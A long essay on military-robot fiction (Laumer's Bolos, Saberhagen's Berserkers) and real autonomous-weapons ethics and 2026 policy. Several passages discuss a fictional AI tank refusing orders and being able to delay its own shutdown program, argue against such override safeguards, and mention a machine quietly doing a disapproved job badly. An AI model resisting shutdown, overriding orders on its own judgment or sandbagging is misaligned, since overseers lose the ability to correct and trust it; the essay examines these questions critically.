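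Merrit has come to the planet Santa Cruz to take command of Nike, a forgotten Bolo. In the Baen text, she is an experimental prototype with far more independence than other tanks of her time, and her designer, stranded on the planet with her, went on improving her for years. When Merrit approaches the depot without the right authorization codes, an ordinary Bolo of her type would either kill him or wait passively. Nike works out that his small craft can't hurt her, thinks for about five seconds and lets him in. She keeps a rifle pointed at his head until he has shown her his records. Her greater independence makes her safer here, because she can hold her fire while she finds out who he is.

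Merrit warns Nike that headquarters would worry about a Bolo as human as she is. Nike asks whether people fear what such a machine might do, or "what it might refuse to do". She calculates that she could hold off the Omega Worm, a program that kills a Bolo for refusing an order, for forty minutes to an hour, and asks him whether that makes her too great a risk. She cannot imagine a Bolo in proper repair rejecting an order. Eventually a traitorous officer gives her one that she refuses, and the program kills her. It worked as its designers intended, by checking the officer's identity, but it could not tell that he had changed sides.

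After Nike's death, the Brigade studies how she fought, removes the limits on later Bolos' awareness and revises the conditions that trigger the Omega Worm. Weber makes a good case against these two safeguards, but he makes it easier by letting readers follow Nike's thoughts, so they know she is honest. A general at a distant headquarters would know only that a fifteen-thousand-ton tank had refused an order and could delay its own shutdown for up to an hour. He would have reason to want some kind of override, even if not this one.

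### The case for trusting an old machine

Laumer presented both sides of this argument in "A Relic of War" (1969). An old Bolo named Bobby has sat for a century in the square of a jungle settlement, on the site of a battle he fought in, and he chats with the townspeople about the war. A government agent, Crewe, arrives to shut him down. The townspeople see no danger in Bobby and claim him as salvage, which would put him outside Crewe's authority.

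When Crewe turns on the transmitter that will deactivate Bobby, the signal wakes an enemy war machine lying in the jungle since the battle. It attacks the town, and Bobby destroys it. The townspeople hold a small celebration and give him a medal. Crewe checks that no other enemy machines are active, and then shuts Bobby down anyway. Bobby accepts this as a soldier should.

The townspeople are right about Bobby, and Crewe's precaution nearly gets them killed. But the attack tests only whether Bobby will still fight a real enemy. Crewe also has to worry that Bobby might one day see an enemy that isn't there. Laumer had shown what that might look like in "The Last Command", published two years earlier in the same magazine. Crewe could also fairly say that the jungle was full of old weapons and that one of them had just attacked a town. Laumer clearly sympathizes with Bobby, but he does not rule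 out that Bobby could become dangerous.

"Field Test" (1976) gives another reason for caution. Its Bolo behaves well, but the generals who built it fail to predict what it will do. They send this first self-aware Bolo into battle only because they are desperate, and they expect it to retreat under nuclear bombardment to save itself. Instead, it charges and breaks the enemy line. When they ask what calculation led it to charge, it answers that it acted for the honor of the regiment.

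Saberhagen came closest to writing a Bolo in "Sign of the Wolf" (1965), set on a colony whose people have gone back to herding sheep and forgotten their machines. When a Berserker approaches, the colony's ancient defense system activates and searches for a human to authorize a response. It finds a young shepherd preoccupied with a wolf that threatens his flock. The system is loyal in that it defends people and waits for their permission, but it shows none of a Bolo's pride or affection. Its deference also gives the colony little real control, because the shepherd does not know what he is authorizing.

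## How well do the two portraits match real hopes and fears about autonomous weapons?

The Bolo resembles a machine that some engineers want to build, one that follows the laws of war better than a frightened soldier does. The Berserker resembles what campaigners want to prevent, a weapon that goes on killing after people can no longer stop it. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then researchers at the University of Cambridge, found a similar pairing across some three hundred works of fiction and non-fiction. Their paper *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) matches each of four hopes with a fear, and one of the pairs is the hope of dominating others and the fear that the machines will rise up. Colossus fits that pair well. The Berserkers fit it loosely, because they may never have disobeyed anyone. People can also worry about a real drone without imagining that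 it will rebel.

### A soldier without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for lawful robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Arkin attributes much of this to fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish to avenge dead friends. A robot feels none of these. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure that someone is hostile, risking only the loss of a machine where a soldier might die.

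Arkin proposed software called an ethical governor, which sits between the part of the robot that picks a target and the weapon. The governor first compares a planned attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon stays locked if the attack breaks any of them or if the robot's orders don't require the attack. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for the weapon and aiming point that would cause the least. Arkin also gave the robot a number representing guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons.

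Laumer's tanks have something like feelings too, but their pride and loyalty mostly move them to act, while the guilt in Arkin's design can only restrain a robot. A governor like his might have made the tank in "Combat Unit" find out who was inside the dome before breaking it open. Arkin asks only that robots behave better than human soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until researchers can show that they do.

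Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied that such rules are useless to a robot that cannot tell whom they protect. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and no sensor can measure that. A fighter may wear ordinary clothes or be trying to surrender, and a farmer may carry a rifle. The law also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, though the two have no common unit. Sharkey made these points around 2010. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, which weakens his objection about recognizing people but doesn't help a machine weigh harm against advantage. Even a machine that did this well would be hard to test, because experienced officers disagree about the right answers.

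Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects that even a careful machine would leave nobody to answer for its mistakes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the buyer that the machine would make unpredictable choices, and the commander can say he did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to send such a weapon to war, and compares it to a child soldier, who also acts with some independence but cannot bear the blame.

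One reply to Sparrow is that the commander chose to use the weapon, and is as responsible for that choice as an officer who orders shelling without knowing who is in the target area. This works fairly well for a machine that attacks one kind of target in one place for a short time, because the commander's choices largely determine whom it can hit. It works less well as the machine decides more. A Bolo might be able to take the blame itself, since Laumer gave it pride and a fear of oblivion, and so it could be punished. But a machine that can suffer from punishment can presumably suffer in battle too, which makes it harder to justify sending it to die in a soldier's place.

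### Can training make a machine dependable?

Arkin's governor is separate from the rest of a robot's software and restrains the robot whatever that software outputs. A Bolo behaves well because its designers gave it good values, which is closer to how AI companies now train their models. Commercial AI is also moving into the military. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, a memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 told the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use.

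An inspector could read the governor's list of prohibitions, but a commander would have to judge a trained machine's values from what it did and said. Nike, the Bolo in David Weber's novella, refused her order openly, so the officer who gave it knew she would not carry it out. A machine that disapproved of an order and quietly did the job badly would be much harder to catch.

### The person in the loop

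Many governments and campaigners want to keep a person "in the loop", which usually means that somebody has to approve each attack. In *EMSIAC Wars*, the literary scholar Mike Ryder (2020) doubts that this person adds much. He discusses Bernard Wolfe's satirical novel *Limbo* (1952), in which each side's EMSIAC computer runs the Third World War by sending troops orders on ticker tape. The survivors blame the computers, but the hero, a surgeon named Martine, sees that people built them and that the soldiers chose to obey the tape. He had escaped the war himself by stealing a plane and smashing the printer on board.

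In the novel, machines take the blame for people. Ryder thinks drone warfare reverses this and makes operators the "human alibis for the machines". Computers do most of the work of flying the drone, finding the target and guiding the missile. The operator's job is to attack, and his employers have few measures of success besides hours flown and targets killed, so he has little reason to refuse. His presence assures everyone that a human made the decision, and gives them someone to blame if the attack goes wrong.

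Ryder bases his argument on the novel and on other theorists of drone war, and does not count how often operators refuse to approve a strike. Some certainly call off strikes, but he is right that a person can approve an attack without really judging it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, mistaking a friend for an enemy as the Bolo does in "The Last Command", and the crew, who had very little time, accepted the classification.

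Ryder's argument also supports Arkin in one respect. Ryder considers a soldier who catches an enemy smoking, off guard, and cannot bring himself to shoot. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou sees something human in that hesitation. Ryder answers that the spared enemy may kill someone later, and that a robot without fear or fatigue might make the better choice. If soldiers already act like machines, putting a soldier in the loop isn't enough to make the decision humane.

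### Weapons nobody can call back

A Berserker ignores any recall, outlasts the war it was made for and builds more of its kind. Real weapons do some of these things, but none now in service does all of them.

Among real weapons, the land mine is most like a Berserker in outlasting the war it was made for. It explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and old mines still kill and injure people every year in countries where the fighting ended decades ago. But a mine can't move, learn or plan, so it resembles a Berserker only in staying armed indefinitely. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, comes closer in choosing its own targets. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at it without anyone approving that particular target. But it hunts only radars, and it runs out of fuel within hours.

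No weapon in service can manufacture copies of itself. Drones come from factories, and people charge their batteries and load their explosives. A country could stop its own drones by no longer supplying them, which was not possible with the Berserkers once they had hidden bases.

Software is different, because it can copy itself. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread by itself through company networks around the world, did billions of dollars of damage and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft, and nobody could recall it. The makers of Stuxnet, an earlier program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, were more careful than the Builders and set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading. The part of the Berserker story about weapons that multiply applies best to programs like these, which the Pentagon's main policy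 on autonomous weapons does not cover (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Scientists have also borrowed the Berserkers to explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. In *The Great Silence* (1983), the physicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the possible explanations, including what is now called the Berserker hypothesis, that self-copying probes destroy any civilization they detect. Brin noted that only one species in the galaxy would ever need to release such probes, which could then kill each new civilization soon after it discovered radio. There is no direct evidence for the probes, and people have survived about a century of broadcasting, though the nearest probe might be far away. The probes would also have to wait for a civilization to reveal itself, whereas Saberhagen's Berserkers kill all life and would have had reason to attack Earth long before it had radios.

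### Small, cheap and numerous

In his 2016 review of Laumer's stories, Alan Brown, a retired reserve officer, doubted that anyone would ever build a machine as loyal and wise as a Bolo. He expected future wars to involve swarms of small networked machines instead of giant tanks. He also described a possible battle in which two armies fight for control of the radio spectrum, and commanders used to letting machines do the fighting are tempted to let them continue without human control.

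Something like this has happened in Ukraine. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and both have fitted some drones with cameras and software that steer them over the last stretch to a target an operator has picked. Under the American definition, such a drone is only semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Making it fully autonomous may mostly require different software.

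It is hard to establish how many weapons already choose their targets without a person. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed. An outside observer often can't tell whether a person picked the target, and the weapon's design may not settle the question. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons can already run fully autonomously and that only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. A change of policy could therefore remove the human decision without any change to the machine.

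The United States is now organizing for Brown's kind of war. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat armored French knights. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that can destroy expensive weapons. A Bolo, as an expensive weapon, would correspond to the knights. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new command, but the officials behind the memo wrote that without new legislation the secretary could delegate the powers he already has.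 The mission they describe is to build "unmanned capabilities" in bulk, which need not be autonomous, since many unmanned weapons still have a human operator.

### The rules in 2026

American policy allows autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing of the weapons. The United States government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term, so the judgment may consist of deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. That kind of judgment would not have saved the Builders from their Berserkers, because they presumably thought carefully about where to release them.

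Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger a rushed revision could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited what commanders and operators could decide. His concern for friendly forces is reasonable, given what happened with the Patriot.

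A Senate panel has approved a bill with more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The ability to end an attack most directly addresses the fear of a Berserker, but it depends on a working link to the weapon, and armies want autonomy because jamming can cut that link.

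International rules are further off. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and UN secretary-general António Guterres wanted the talks to start before the end of the year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The convention's decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

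Early on November 21, the delegates agreed to two more years of talks to work out a possible agreement by 2028. They left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the delegates now have a text to write but the main military powers have promised nothing. Some observers want willing countries to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and Israel never joined.

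### Do the stories shape what people think?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners for a ban of using the phrase "killer robots" to exploit fears created by movies. In an earlier survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found that the phrase made no difference to public support for a ban. She and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a larger test, which they reported in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) and summarized for the political science site Good Authority.

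Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterward, which tested whether thinking about robot films makes people more hostile to the weapons. Answering the film questions first had no significant effect on opposition overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots." However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the heaviest viewers were more opposed still if the film questions came first.

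The result for heavy viewers is weaker evidence than the effect of question order, because Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but couldn't randomize how many films people had seen. People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The effect of question order, though, appeared only in a small part of the sample. The survey also can't show whether decades of robot films have shifted everyone's views together, because almost everyone has been exposed to them. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

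Arguments about military need seem to affect public opinion more than films do. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A government may therefore win support by saying that its enemies already have them.

Fiction may influence what people can picture more than what they support. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and then a very good one. The students imagined bad futures easily, often borrowing directly from *The Terminator*, and about a third used a film as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague,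 with better hospitals and safer streets. They did not expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur.

This was a small study of young people in one city, and it was about AI in general, not weapons. If the pattern holds more widely, the Berserker is easier to imagine than the Bolo, regardless of which is more realistic. Most people can picture a machine that kills everyone without having read Saberhagen, but Laumer's detailed version of a war machine that people could trust is much less famous than the Terminator.
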